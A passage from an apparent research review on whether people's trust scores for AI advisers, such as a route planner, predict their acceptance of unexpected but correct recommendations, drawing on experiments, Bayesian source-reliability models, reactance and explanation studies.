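A trust score should also predict acceptance better than measures that are easier to collect. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) compared a disposition inventory with whether the person follows the agent's first recommendation, which the agent can observe without asking any questions.

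The analysis used three datasets from the task described earlier, in which a robot recommends whether to wear protective gear in each building. All participants filled in the inventory before starting. The table shows how each measure related to the share of later recommendations they followed, after accounting for which version of the robot they had.

| Participants in the analysis | Buildings | One point more on the disposition inventory | Following the first recommendation |
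|---|---|---|---|
| 198 online workers | 24 | +0.7 points (not significant) | +8.6 points |
| 49 West Point cadets | 120 | +0.4 points (not significant) | +4.3 points |
| 148 online workers | 45 | −5.2 points | +11.5 points |

The first choice predicted later compliance in all three datasets. Disposition to trust didn't predict compliance in two of them, and in the third, people with higher disposition scores complied less. Gurney and colleagues also found that disposition didn't predict the first choice in any dataset, though the inventory's developers would have expected it to.

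This is strong evidence against using that inventory, but weaker evidence against trust scores in general. The inventory's 12 items are about people, such as "In general, most folks keep their promises", and its developers designed it to predict what online shoppers would do. McGrath and colleagues found that readiness to trust other people has little to do with trust in a particular AI, so someone who trusts people can still doubt a robot's chemical sensor.

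The first choice didn't predict compliance very well either. Among the 198 online workers, adding it to the model raised the explained variation from 42.0% to 45.2%. It did better in the 45-building study, where it raised the figure from 4.0% to 12.5%. Whether people followed the robot's next recommendation after its first mistake was a better predictor. Those who did complied about 19 points more often in the remaining buildings. But among the cadets, compliance over the first mission of 15 buildings didn't predict compliance in later missions, perhaps because they worked with a different robot each time.

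It's also unclear whether someone who follows the robot at the first building trusts it or just tends to do as they're told. This doesn't matter much for predicting behaviour, but it means that early compliance can't be used as a measure of trust. It would be more useful to record whether drivers follow the planner's first few ordinary suggestions, and then test whether adding the trust score improves the prediction of who takes the farm lanes. If it doesn't, the questionnaire adds nothing to the data the planner could collect without it.

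Liking an agent is an even less reliable predictor of whether people accept its recommendations. Georgia Tech describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni that compared humanlike and robotic agents. In one, people answered trivia questions, saw the AI's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less often they changed their answer. In another, people made moral judgements, such as what to do about being undercharged at a restaurant. Again, they preferred the humanlike agent but listened more to the robotic one.

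The pattern was less clear in the other two experiments. In a prisoner's dilemma game, people cooperated less with the humanlike agent over time, while their cooperation with the robotic one stayed steady, but the game didn't test whether people accept advice. In a driving simulation, people didn't consistently obey either agent. These experiments are a good reason not to treat a favourable rating as a trust score. They don't show that trust itself lowers acceptance, because people can find an agent humanlike or pleasant without expecting it to be right.

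### How ordinary advice can create the correlation

Most of the correlations so far combine advice that people expected with advice they didn't. This can make trust look like a good predictor of acceptance even if it is unrelated to whether people accept unexpected advice.

Suppose that 80% of the route planner's recommendations are expected. Drivers who trust it accept 95% of these, and drivers who don't trust it accept 85%, perhaps because they sometimes check another map. Both groups accept half of the unexpected recommendations. Overall acceptance is then

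0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% for high trust,

0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50% = 78% for low trust.

With enough drivers, a researcher would find that trust predicts overall acceptance. But the whole difference in acceptance between more and less trusting drivers would come from routes like the usual motorway. A driver's trust score wouldn't help predict whether they take the farm lanes.

Pooling expected and unexpected recommendations can also hide a real relationship between trust and acceptance. In the second case below, trust makes no difference to whether people accept expected recommendations but a large difference to whether they accept unexpected ones.

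| Case | Drivers | Expected advice accepted | Surprises accepted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust matters only for expected advice | High trust | 95% | 50% | 86% |
| | Low trust | 85% | 50% | 78% |
| Trust matters only for surprises | High trust | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| | Low trust | 95% | 40% | 84% |

The gap in overall acceptance is 8 points in the first case and 4 in the second. A researcher who looked only at overall acceptance would conclude that trust matters twice as much in the first case, even though trust doesn't predict who accepts an unexpected recommendation there.

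The remedy is to analyse surprises separately, or to fit a model that lets the effect of trust depend on surprise. For correct recommendations, this could be

log odds of acceptance = a + bT + cU + dTU,

where T is the trust score and U is 1 if the recommendation was unexpected and 0 if it was expected. The effect of trust is b for expected recommendations and b + d for unexpected ones, so our question is about b + d. If T is 1 for high trust and 0 for low trust, the first case in the table has b = 1.21 and d = −1.21, which add up to zero. The second has b = 0 and d = 0.81. A model without the terms for U would report a positive effect of trust in both. (With several decisions per driver, the model also has to allow for the fact that one driver's decisions tend to resemble each other.)

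This is a serious problem for using Patton's average to answer our question, because a correlation of 0.15 across all advice is compatible with either a stronger relationship or no relationship for unexpected advice.

### An unexpected recommendation from a good or bad agent

Tokushige, Narumi and colleagues (2017) came closest to testing the full question in *Trust Lengthens Decision Time on Unexpected Recommendations in Human-agent Interaction*. They asked whether people would accept an unexpected, sometimes irrational, but correct recommendation from an agent they trust.

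In two experiments, participants played a game in which they chose a path after seeing an agent's recommendation. Some had an agent that gave correct recommendations, and others had a faulty one. Once participants were used to their agent, it recommended something unexpected.

Participants whose agent had been correct earlier gave it higher trust scores on a questionnaire. But the number of people who accepted the unexpected recommendation did not differ significantly between the two groups.

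This fits Patton and Wickens' finding that reliability affects trust more than behaviour. It also goes further, because it concerns only the recommendation that matters for our question, without including dozens of ordinary ones. Since the experimenters controlled the agent's record, the difference in trust between the groups can't just be due to trusting people choosing a better agent.

However, a non-significant result doesn't rule out a real difference, and an experiment like this needs a large sample to detect one. Suppose that trust and accepting the unexpected recommendation correlate at 0.3, which is twice Patton's average, and that about half of people accept. Someone whose trust is one standard deviation higher is then about 15 percentage points more likely to accept. If a good record raises average trust by that much, acceptance should rise by about 15 points, and the experiment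 would need around 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the record raises trust by only half a standard deviation, it would need about 700 in each group.

The result is therefore evidence that trust doesn't *determine* whether people accept unexpected but correct recommendations. It provides much weaker evidence about whether trust has a modest effect.

Comparing groups also doesn't show whether a person's trust predicts their decision. Even if equal numbers accepted the recommendation in both groups, the people who accepted could have been the most trusting members of each. A researcher has to relate each person's trust score to their decision among people who had the same agent.

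When the recommendation wasn't rational, people who trusted the agent took significantly longer to decide. They may have had to weigh the agent's good record against how wrong the path looked, while people who distrusted it could dismiss the path at once. If so, trust can make people consider a surprising recommendation more seriously without making them accept it. But they could also have been slower because they were more startled, since they hadn't expected a good agent to recommend something strange.

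Like most of the robot experiments, this one can't measure discrimination, because its two conditions differ in the agent's earlier record, not in whether the unexpected recommendation is correct.

### Trust reported just before the decision

The best evidence that trust predicts acceptance comes from *Adjust for Trust*, by Srinivasan and Thomason. They analysed only cases where the AI contradicted an answer the person had already given, and they separated correct advice from wrong advice.

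Twenty doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from descriptions of their symptoms, choosing from four conditions. For each patient, the doctor gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and how confident it was, and made a final choice. The doctor then learned the right answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task. Srinivasan and Thomason used each rating to predict what the doctor did with the next patient.

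Doctors accepted more of the AI's advice, both correct and wrong, when they trusted it more. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 40% at other times. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Two further experiments, each with 30 laypeople answering science questions, showed the same pattern.

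When the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the patient had a 32% chance of getting the correct diagnosis if the doctor's trust in the AI was low, and a 60% chance otherwise.

#### Why this rating may predict better

The rating has advantages over the scores in most of the other studies. It measures the person's current opinion of this AI's help with this task, usually less than a minute before the next decision, while a disposition inventory measures something much more general. It also comes before the AI's next diagnosis, so it can't be a reaction to that diagnosis, unlike the ratings that Pharmer and colleagues collected at the end.

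The trust score also seems to reflect more than the AI's recent accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate people's trust from the record of their session. The AI's accuracy over the last five problems correlated with reported trust at only 0.35, and their best model reached 0.51. These results don't show that whatever else the score reflects is what predicts people's behaviour.

Asking people to rate their trust after every problem might have changed how they treated the AI, a concern McGrath and colleagues had about longer questionnaires. Srinivasan and Thomason checked this with the science questions. People switched to the AI's answer in 48.6% of disagreements when they had to report their trust and 49.9% when they didn't, so any effect was probably small.

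#### Why the correlations look so high

Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and the switch rate, but these aren't comparable to Patton's 0.15. They calculated the correlations from the average switch rate at each level of trust, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions.

Suppose the chance that people switch to the agent's recommendation rises steadily from 30% at a trust rating of 0 to 60% at a rating of 10. The average switching rates at the eleven ratings would then correlate perfectly with trust. But people who give a rating of 9 would still reject the recommendation 43% of the time. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5, the correlation between a rating and a single decision would be only about 0.15.

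The doctors' results show a stronger relationship. If a third of the relevant decisions were made when trust was low, the gap between 68% and 40% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. That is useful, but a researcher using trust to predict individual decisions would still get many of them wrong.

#### People or moments?

Srinivasan and Thomason combined decisions from different people, so doctors with generally low trust contribute most of the low-trust cases. The result could mean that trusting doctors accept more corrections than distrustful ones, or that the same doctor accepts more corrections after the AI has earned some trust and fewer after it has made a mistake. Only the first explanation would show that a trust score predicts which people will accept an unexpected recommendation.

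A few stubborn doctors could account for a fair part of the difference in acceptance between low and high trust, and there isn't enough data per person to tell whether they do. Given how accurate the doctors and the AI were, we would expect roughly 107 cases in which the AI correctly contradicted a doctor, or about five per doctor. When Srinivasan and Thomason calculated rates for each person in their later experiments, most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough cases at low or high trust.

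Skill might also explain some of the relationship between trust and acceptance. A doctor who is good at diagnosis has less reason both to trust the AI and to accept its recommendations. Participants rated their confidence in each initial answer, so a researcher could compare decisions made with equal confidence and see how much of the relationship remains.

#### Were the disagreements surprising?

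People who disagreed with the AI did not necessarily find its answer surprising. The researchers chose science questions that weren't obvious and offered only the right answer and the most plausible wrong one, so many people who disagreed may have been nearly undecided between the two. The doctors had four options, so the AI could have recommended a diagnosis they thought very unlikely, but nobody recorded how likely they thought each diagnosis was.

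Trust might affect acceptance most when people are unsure. If a driver thinks two routes are almost equally good, even a little trust in the planner could be enough for them to take the one it recommends. If they think the recommended farm lanes have a 5% chance of being fastest, a moderate amount of trust may not be enough. The strong results for doctors could therefore come mostly from cases where they were unsure, and trust might not predict acceptance of recommendations that looked wrong to them.

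No experiment seems to have measured trust in the agent first and then varied both how surprising its recommendations were and whether they were correct. Tokushige and colleagues tested surprising recommendations but no faulty ones, while Srinivasan and Thomason tested correct and faulty advice but didn't measure surprise. Existing methods could combine the two in one experiment. Drivers would rate their trust after a few ordinary trips, estimate each route's chances, and receive a mix of expected and improbable routes, some correct and some faulty.

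An experimenter would need about 350 drivers for an 80% chance of detecting a relationship between trust and accepting unexpected but correct recommendations, if the two correlate at 0.15 and each driver gets one such recommendation. Showing that trust is more closely related to accepting correct unexpected recommendations than faulty ones would require about 700 drivers, even if trust were unrelated to accepting the faulty ones.

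## Why people who trust the agent still reject a correct surprise

A driver who trusts the route planner can still have good reason to refuse the farm lanes. If the lanes looked unlikely enough to begin with, even a lot of trust won't justify taking them. A simple probability model shows how much trust the driver would need.

### How much trust it takes

Suppose there are only two routes, the motorway and the lanes. The driver thinks the planner is either reliable, in which case it picks the faster route 95% of the time, or unreliable, in which case it does no better than a coin toss. Let R be the probability the driver gives to its being reliable. (This is a simplified form of trust, because it covers the planner's ability but not its makers' motives.) The driver should then expect the planner to be right with probability

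a = 0.95R + 0.5(1 − R) = 0.5 + 0.45R.

Let p be the probability the driver gave the lanes before the planner recommended them. By Bayes' rule, the probability afterwards is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

A driver who only wants the faster route takes the lanes if p′ is above one half, which happens when p > 1 − a.

If R is 0.8, then a is 0.86, and the driver accepts only if they gave the lanes more than a 14% chance. If they gave the lanes a 10% chance, the recommendation raises this to 0.086 / (0.086 + 0.126) = 0.41, which is still below 0.5, so they stay on the motorway. Their belief has moved a long way towards the planner's recommendation, but an experimenter who records only the route would see a rejection.

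The recommendation also lowers the driver's opinion of the planner. Given what this driver believes about the roads, a reliable planner had only a 14% chance of recommending the lanes (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90), while an unreliable one had a 50% chance. The unexpected recommendation is therefore evidence that the planner is unreliable, and R falls from 0.80 to 0.53. If the driver had thought the lanes 90% likely to be faster, the same recommendation would have raised that probability to 98% and R to 0.87.

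| Chance the driver gave the lanes | Chance after the recommendation | R after the recommendation | R needed to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.35 | No value is high enough |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.53 | Above 0.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.65 | Above 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.77 | Above 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.87 | Any value |

The second and third columns assume that R starts at 0.80.

In this model, trust can change the decision only if the driver thought, before the recommendation, that the lanes had between a 5% and a 50% chance of being faster. Above 50%, the driver would take the lanes anyway. Below 5%, even a driver who is certain that the planner is reliable should refuse, because one of the planner's rare mistakes is still more likely than the lanes being faster.

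Even between 5% and 50%, a trust score may predict acceptance badly. A driver with R = 0.9 who gave the lanes a 6% chance will reject them, while a driver with R = 0.4 who gave them 35% will accept. If drivers differ a lot in how odd the lanes look to them, those differences can outweigh the differences in trust, even though more trust would make each driver more willing to accept.

After R falls to 0.53, the driver will also refuse the next surprising recommendation unless they already thought it had at least a 26% chance of being right, up from 14% before the fall. If they learned that the lanes had been faster, R would rise to 0.88. But a driver who stays on the motorway usually never finds out, so a correct recommendation can lower their trust in the planner.

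### Where the model comes from

Philosophers use similar models to study when to believe a witness. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two of them. In the model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable witness is always right and an unreliable one answers at random. With R = 0.8 and a 10% chance for the lanes, this model would leave our driver undecided, at 50%. It also lacks our model's lower limit of 5%, because someone who is sure that a witness never errs should believe almost anything the witness says. Our limit comes from assuming that even a reliable planner makes mistakes.

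In the other model, by Erik Olsson, a source can be worse than random, so its reports count as evidence for the opposite. This could describe a driver who suspects the planner of sending people down slow lanes to clear the motorway. For that driver, *a* is below one half, so the recommendation makes the lanes look even worse.

Economists have used the same reasoning to explain media bias. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models consumers who are unsure how good a news source is and rate it more highly when its reports match what they already expected. News firms in the model therefore slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs to build a reputation for quality. They slant less when customers get independent evidence about the truth. By the same logic, a company that wanted good ratings for its route planner might benefit from recommending the motorway, especially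 if drivers rarely learn how fast the lanes would have been.

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people revised their opinion of a source according to how expected its claim was, and that how much a claim influenced them depended on how reliable they thought the source was. For example, a nurse or a drug addict might say that the best remedies for a severe cough include plenty to drink, or that they include valium. But participants were rating fictional people, and the valium claim looks like bad advice rather than a correct surprise.

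#### Second opinions and long lists

A second source can make a surprising recommendation believable. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an implausible report from several independent witnesses can inspire more confidence than a plausible one. In our model, suppose a second planner with the same R of 0.8 also recommends the lanes. The driver's 10% then rises to 81%, and R for the first planner recovers from 0.53 to 0.77. This works only if the planners are independent, because two apps that use the same map could easily make the same mistake.

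A low probability can also mean different things depending on how many options there are. A newspaper that reports the winning lottery number reports something very improbable, but readers don't trust it less for that. Suppose the driver has 20 possible routes and gives each a 5% chance. If the planner's mistakes are spread evenly over the other routes, its recommendation leaves R at 0.80 and raises the recommended route from 5% to 77%. With only two routes, it would rise from 5% to 24%. This is another reason to ask how likely people think *every* option is, since a 5% chance may reflect either strong confidence in another route or no opinion.

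### Do people update like this?

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people each looked at 160 photos of faces and estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An AI then labeled each photo "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. The AI was right about 76% of the photos, compared with 62% for participants' first estimates.

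When participants had put the probability that someone was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI labeled that person "Over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. This is a larger increase than Bayes' rule justifies, at least if people treat the AI's label as independent of what they saw in the photo. The AI gave that label to about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, so even a participant who started at 10% should have ended at about 23%.

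People who were nearly undecided changed their estimates too little. Someone who starts at 45% should rise to about 69% when the AI says "Over 21", but participants in that range moved by only about 8 points. Even when the researchers adjusted the Bayesian model to treat people's real beliefs as less extreme than their reported ones, it fitted worse than the competing models.

Under a rule that fitted better on average, people find the closest belief that agrees with the AI, then move part of the way there. If the AI says "Over 21", the closest such belief for someone who doubts this is 50%. The average participant moved 56% of the way, which would take someone from 2.5% to about 29%.

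People who follow this rule never become more than 50% confident in an answer they had thought unlikely, so they never come to favour it, even when they give the AI a lot of weight. In a more flexible version, "Over 21" can mean a belief of at least 68%. With that version's average estimates, people change sides only if their initial belief is above about 37%. Under either version, the AI could change people's beliefs a great deal without getting them to accept a real surprise.

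The better rule doesn't describe everyone. The Bayesian model fitted about a third of participants better than the flexible version did. And 32 people never changed an estimate in 160 rounds, although on average they thought the AI was right 62% of the time.

Half of the participants were told that the AI was right about 76% of the time and better than most humans, but they revised their estimates in much the same way as those who weren't told. Accurate information about a planner's record may therefore not be enough to get drivers to accept its unexpected recommendations.

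#### Other objections to the Bayesian model

If researchers can assume whatever they like about how people think the AI produces its recommendations, the Bayesian model can explain almost any change in belief. The only exception is when someone who was completely certain changes their mind, which Bayes' rule doesn't allow. To test the model properly, an experimenter has to ask drivers for p and R before the recommendation rather than infer them from what the drivers did.

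Merdes and colleagues argue that the models may not be good guides to what people *should* believe, because people judge a source by their existing beliefs, which may be wrong. A driver who is mistakenly sure that the lanes are slow will think less of the planner for recommending them, and will then dismiss its next recommendation too because of that low opinion. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the models they compare solves this problem.

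### Advice that is too far from one's own answer

Perhaps people give less weight to advice the further it is from their own estimate. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, use a common measure of this weight:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose a driver expects a trip to take 40 minutes. If the planner says 50, they revise their estimate to 45, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. If it says 100, they revise it to 52, giving the advice a weight of 0.2. The driver gives less weight to the more distant advice, even though it changes their estimate more.

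In the photo experiment, participants who started further from the AI's answer closed a larger share of the gap, whereas discounting predicts a smaller share. "Over 21" was right 73% of the time, so we can treat it as an estimate of 73%. Participants who started at 10% or below moved about 41% of the way to that estimate, while those who started at around 45% moved about 28% of the way. This is only a rough test because the AI didn't give a number.

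This may not apply to drivers who know the roads well. Participants typically gave their first estimate after about four seconds, and many of the extreme estimates were probably guesses. Someone who has driven past the lanes for ten years might be much less willing to change their estimate. An experimenter could test this by having a planner estimate travel times on both familiar and unfamiliar roads.

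### Confidence in one's own answer

In the two-route model, self-confidence matters exactly as much as trust. A driver who gives the lanes a probability of p is 1 − p sure of the motorway, so the condition for accepting, p > 1 − a, is the same as a > 1 − p. The driver should follow the planner if they think it is more likely to be right about this trip than they are. With R = 0.8, a driver who is 80% sure of the motorway should follow the planner, and one who is 90% sure should not. A trust questionnaire measures the driver's opinion of the planner but not their self-confidence.

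Patton tested both sides in a game where people had to identify the hostile ship among several on a screen. After playing with and without an automated aid, 86 participants chose whether to switch it on. The table shows average accuracy across all rounds, and averages for the other measures across only the rounds where participants had that choice.

| Ships on screen | Accuracy | Self-confidence | Trust in the aid | Rounds with the aid on |
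|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 3.31 | 3.20 | 45% |
| 28 | 49% | 2.17 | 3.49 | 83% |

Use of the aid nearly doubled, while trust in it hardly changed. The big difference was in how people rated themselves. (The two rows come from different groups of people, and harder games could also have encouraged them to use the aid for other reasons.)

Self-confidence also predicted use of the aid better than trust did across all the rounds. Use correlated at 0.12 with trust, −0.28 with self-confidence and 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence. The difference between the two therefore predicted use only slightly better than self-confidence alone, and left about 90% of the variation in use unexplained.

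An earlier experiment by Patton shows a similar pattern. People sorted packages and had two chances to switch on a reminder to dispatch a truck. Those who never used the reminder trusted it less than the others did, but those who used it once trusted it about as much as those who used it twice. Self-confidence was highest among those who never used it and lowest among those who used it both times. It seems that very low trust can stop people from using an aid, but once they have some trust in it, their self-confidence matters more.

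In both experiments, people gave their ratings after choosing. As in the maze experiments, they were choosing whether to have an aid, not whether to accept an unexpected recommendation from one.

#### People who report more trust and follow less

Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, found that the same people could report more trust and follow advice less. They had 529 people play a game in which they split restaurant bills with two simulated diners and repeatedly chose between a cheap hotdog and an expensive lobster. The best choice depended on how the other diners responded. Players could move the mouse over an assistant called the Dining Guru to see which dish it recommended.

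Before playing, participants rated how familiar they were with games like this. Those who were one standard deviation more familiar reported 0.24 standard deviations more trust in the Guru afterwards, but followed its advice 0.29 standard deviations less. They also tended to do worse on a test of the game's rules, so self-rated familiarity was a poor sign of skill.

Schaffer and colleagues suggest that these players may have thought the Guru gave good advice but that they could do better. They were probably wrong, because participants made the best choice 59% of the time, compared with 78% for the Guru when it worked properly and 60% for its worst version. Another possibility is that people who exaggerate their familiarity with a game also give polite answers about the assistant. Some of the low adherence may also come from players who never looked at the advice, rather than from players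 who saw a surprising recommendation and rejected it.

Self-confidence also mattered in the photo experiment. People who thought the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate gave its recommendations about 0.034 more weight, on a scale from 0 to 1. People who were 10 points more confident in their own estimates gave the AI's recommendations 0.028 less weight. The average weight was 0.34, so neither effect was large.

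### Doing the opposite

Some people may reject advice because they resent it. Psychologists call this *reactance*, the urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to have restricted. A driver who has chosen the motorway might feel pushed around by the planner and become more determined to stick to that route.

In *Reactance to Recommendations*, Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) tested this in four experiments with university students. In the first, 130 students compared four granola bars. Bar C, one of the two best, was tastier and had fewer calories than bar B. Some students then read that a health magazine strongly recommended C or strongly recommended against it. C was the choice of 71% of students when the magazine recommended it and 93% when the magazine recommended against it. The same recommendations from a shopper at a taste test made almost no difference (60% chose C when the shopper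 recommended it and 59% when the shopper recommended against it).

The second experiment used only expert recommendations and varied whether students' choices affected which bar they might receive. When their choices counted, students again defied the expert. 95% picked C after a warning against it, compared with 65% after a recommendation. When any bar they received would be random, only 44% picked C after the warning. Experiments that ask what people *would* do, or what a fictional person should do, could therefore miss reactance.

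The last two experiments measured how prone each student was to reactance, with statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". After a warning against C, 79% of the more reactant students chose it, compared with 36% of the others. When the choice was between cars and the warning came from a car magazine, the figures were 92% and 52%.

The most important result for our question is that the expert provoked a backlash but the shopper didn't. Believing that an agent is competent might make some people less likely to accept its unexpected recommendations. If it makes others more likely to accept them, the two effects could partly cancel out, leaving trust only weakly correlated with acceptance overall.

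However, every group in the four experiments received a recommendation, so we don't know how many students would have chosen C anyway. The first experiment also had only about 16 students in each condition. The advisers were magazines rather than machines, and a driver might resent a magazine's opinion but not a planner's, or the other way round. The researchers inferred students' first preferences instead of asking, and nothing shows that the unwelcome advice was correct.

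Reactance and distrust are easy to confuse because both lead people to do the reverse of what the agent recommends. In Olsson's model, people who distrust a source treat its advice as evidence for the opposite, so they must think it is wrong more often than right. The students, however, defied a source they had reason to think was an expert.

### Deciding whether to use the advice at all

Vodrahalli and colleagues propose that people first decide whether to use advice (activation), then how much to change their answer (integration). Trust might affect only activation.

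In the study, crowdworkers identified art periods, American cities, sarcastic comments or people's income levels. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw advice and could then move the slider. The advice for each task was always the average answer of earlier participants, but half the crowdworkers were told it came from an AI and half were told it came from humans.

The label affected how often people moved the slider. In the art task, they did so 52% of the time for "AI" advice and 46% for "human" advice. In the sarcasm task, where most people thought humans would do better, the figures were 34% and 40%. But when people did change an answer, the weight they gave the advice did not differ significantly between the two labels.

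The researchers also asked participants whether an AI or the average person would be better at the task. Participants whose belief favoured their adviser one standard deviation more strongly had about 28% higher odds of using the advice, but this belief had almost no relation to how much they then changed their answers. Participants who were one standard deviation more confident in their first answer had about 44% lower odds of using the advice, and they changed their answers less when they did use it.

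Someone who takes the advice into account may still reject it. If they first thought the recommended route was unlikely to be better, the advice can raise their estimate a lot and still leave them on the motorway. This would fit the results of Tokushige and colleagues' path game, where people who trusted the agent decided more slowly.

The evidence that trust affects activation is not entirely consistent. When the researchers repeated the art task and described the advice as 65%, 80% or 95% accurate, stronger belief in the source was associated with more use of the advice only in the 80% version. Among 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy patients' skin, belief in the source didn't significantly predict either stage, though a sample that small could easily miss a real effect. The effect of confidence was more consistent, since the dermatologists too used the advice less when they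 were surer of their first answer.

### How to tell the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations could be true, even of the same driver, but they predict different results if an experimenter asks for probabilities before and after the recommendation.

| Explanation | What an experimenter should see |
|---|---|
| Probability model | Trust affects the choice of drivers who gave the lanes a 5–50% chance, but not of other drivers |
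| Distance discounting | The further the planner's estimate is from the driver's, the smaller the share of the gap the driver closes |
| Self-confidence | Drivers who think they are good at choosing routes refuse more often |
| Reactance | Drivers choose the motorway *more* often than drivers who got no recommendation |
| Two stages | Trust predicts who changes their estimate, but not how much they change it |

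The self-confidence prediction needs an extra check, because the probability model also predicts that confident drivers will refuse more often. In that model, self-confidence affects refusal only by changing the chance the driver gives to each route. The experimenter can therefore compare drivers who gave the lanes the same chance and trust the planner equally. If the drivers who are more confident in their own route-finding still refuse more often, the probability model is incomplete.

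The test for reactance needs a control group that receives no recommendation. It should also include both drivers who are free to choose and drivers who must follow an employer's rules, because people will probably resent the planner more when it seems to threaten a choice they thought was theirs. The recommendation should also be easy to carry out, as the kitchen game showed.

### When it is reasonable to reject good advice

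Suppose the lanes are faster than the motorway on 10% of trips, as the driver estimates, and the planner is right 86% of the time whichever route is faster. Over 1,000 trips, the planner correctly recommends the lanes on 86 of the 100 trips where they are faster, and wrongly recommends them on 126 of the 900 where the motorway is faster. A driver who refuses all 212 of these surprising recommendations misses 86 faster trips but avoids 126 slower ones.

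This driver can't tell the 86 correct recommendations from the other 126, so refusing is the better policy if following a wrong one wastes as much time as following a correct one saves. An experimenter who showed the driver only the 86 correct recommendations would still count every refusal as a mistake.

The best choice can change when the possible gain and loss are unequal. Suppose the lanes save 40 minutes when they are faster and add 20 when they are slower. If the driver gives them a 41% chance of being faster, the expected saving is about 16 minutes and the expected loss about 12, so the driver should take them despite thinking they are probably slower. With Landrum and colleagues' chest-pain advice, a person can be right to reject the advice despite thinking it is probably correct, because even a small chance of a heart attack can justify going to hospital.

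Whether a driver has good reason to reject a route also depends on what the driver knows that the planner doesn't. A driver who has just seen a flooded lane has good reason to ignore a planner that has no information about floods, even if the planner is usually more accurate. If the driver's doubts come from an old traffic report that the planner has already taken into account, the driver has much less reason to overrule the planner.

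A driver's refusal can also follow reasonably from a false belief. Suppose the driver thinks the lanes are faster on 10% of such trips, when the true figure is 30%. Out of 1,000 trips, the planner would then recommend the lanes correctly on 258 and wrongly on 98, so the driver would do better to accept. This driver trusts the planner about as much as its accuracy warrants but underestimates how often the lanes are faster, which a trust questionnaire wouldn't detect.

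## What an explanation changes: the trust score, acceptance or both

A route planner that recommends the farm lanes could explain that an accident has closed part of the motorway. If trusting the planner and following it were the same thing, an explanation that raised either drivers' trust scores or the number who took the lanes would raise both. Experimenters can test this by giving only some people an explanation and checking whether trust scores, acceptance or both change.

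However, a driver who hears about the accident may take the lanes because the motorway now looks slow, without thinking any better of the planner. Acceptance and the trust score could therefore both rise even if trust had no effect on the decision. If only the trust score rises, the explanation may still have affected behaviour, but too little for the experiment to detect.

### When attitudes change and behaviour doesn't

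In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 126 people who had to find the one hostile ship among six by moving their own ship and watching which of the others responded. From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the most likely suspect and was right 87% of the time. Half the participants also saw a sentence giving the aid's reason, such as that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves.

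Participants who saw the explanation reported more trust in the aid afterwards than those who didn't (5.49 out of 7, against 5.03). But they agreed with it only slightly more often (88% of trials, against 86%), and the difference wasn't significant. When the aid was wrong, they agreed with it 74% of the time, against 68% for those who saw no explanation, and that difference wasn't significant either. They do seem to have read the explanation, because they paused for longer when it first appeared.

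Patton and colleagues see this as further evidence that trust and dependence are only loosely connected. But the result is also roughly what we would expect if trust did affect behaviour. The explanation raised trust by 0.37 standard deviations. Suppose that trust drives compliance and that the two correlate at 0.45, as they did in the ship-steering experiment with Caskade. If the explanation worked only through trust, compliance should have risen by 0.45 × 0.37 = 0.17 standard deviations. It actually rose by 0.18. An experiment would need about 540 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and this one had about 63.

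Nobody recorded which ship people suspected before the aid appeared, so the 88% doesn't measure how often people changed their minds. Participants rated their trust only at the end, after two final rounds without the aid.

In the other example, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked 16 hospital nurses and ward managers to accept or decline an AI's suggestions for changing a shift plan. Each participant saw six suggestions with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. On average, they accepted 4.50 of the six with explanations and 4.44 of the six without.

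In interviews, 11 participants called the explanations meaningful and useful, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. But neither behaviour nor scores on the trust questionnaire differed significantly. Only the way people talked about the advice changed, and some of that may have come from the interviewer, who asked at least one participant the leading question of whether the explanations had helped to improve trust. The evacuation researchers asked a similar leading question.

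With explanations, people also spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice and a smaller share looking at the shift plan. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people and partly replaced their own checking. That would be worrying if true, because planners need to look at the plan to notice a bad suggestion. But the experiment can't show whether people checked less well, since it didn't separate correct suggestions from faulty ones. With 16 people, it could also have missed a change of about one suggestion in six.

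### When explanations make good and bad advice more persuasive

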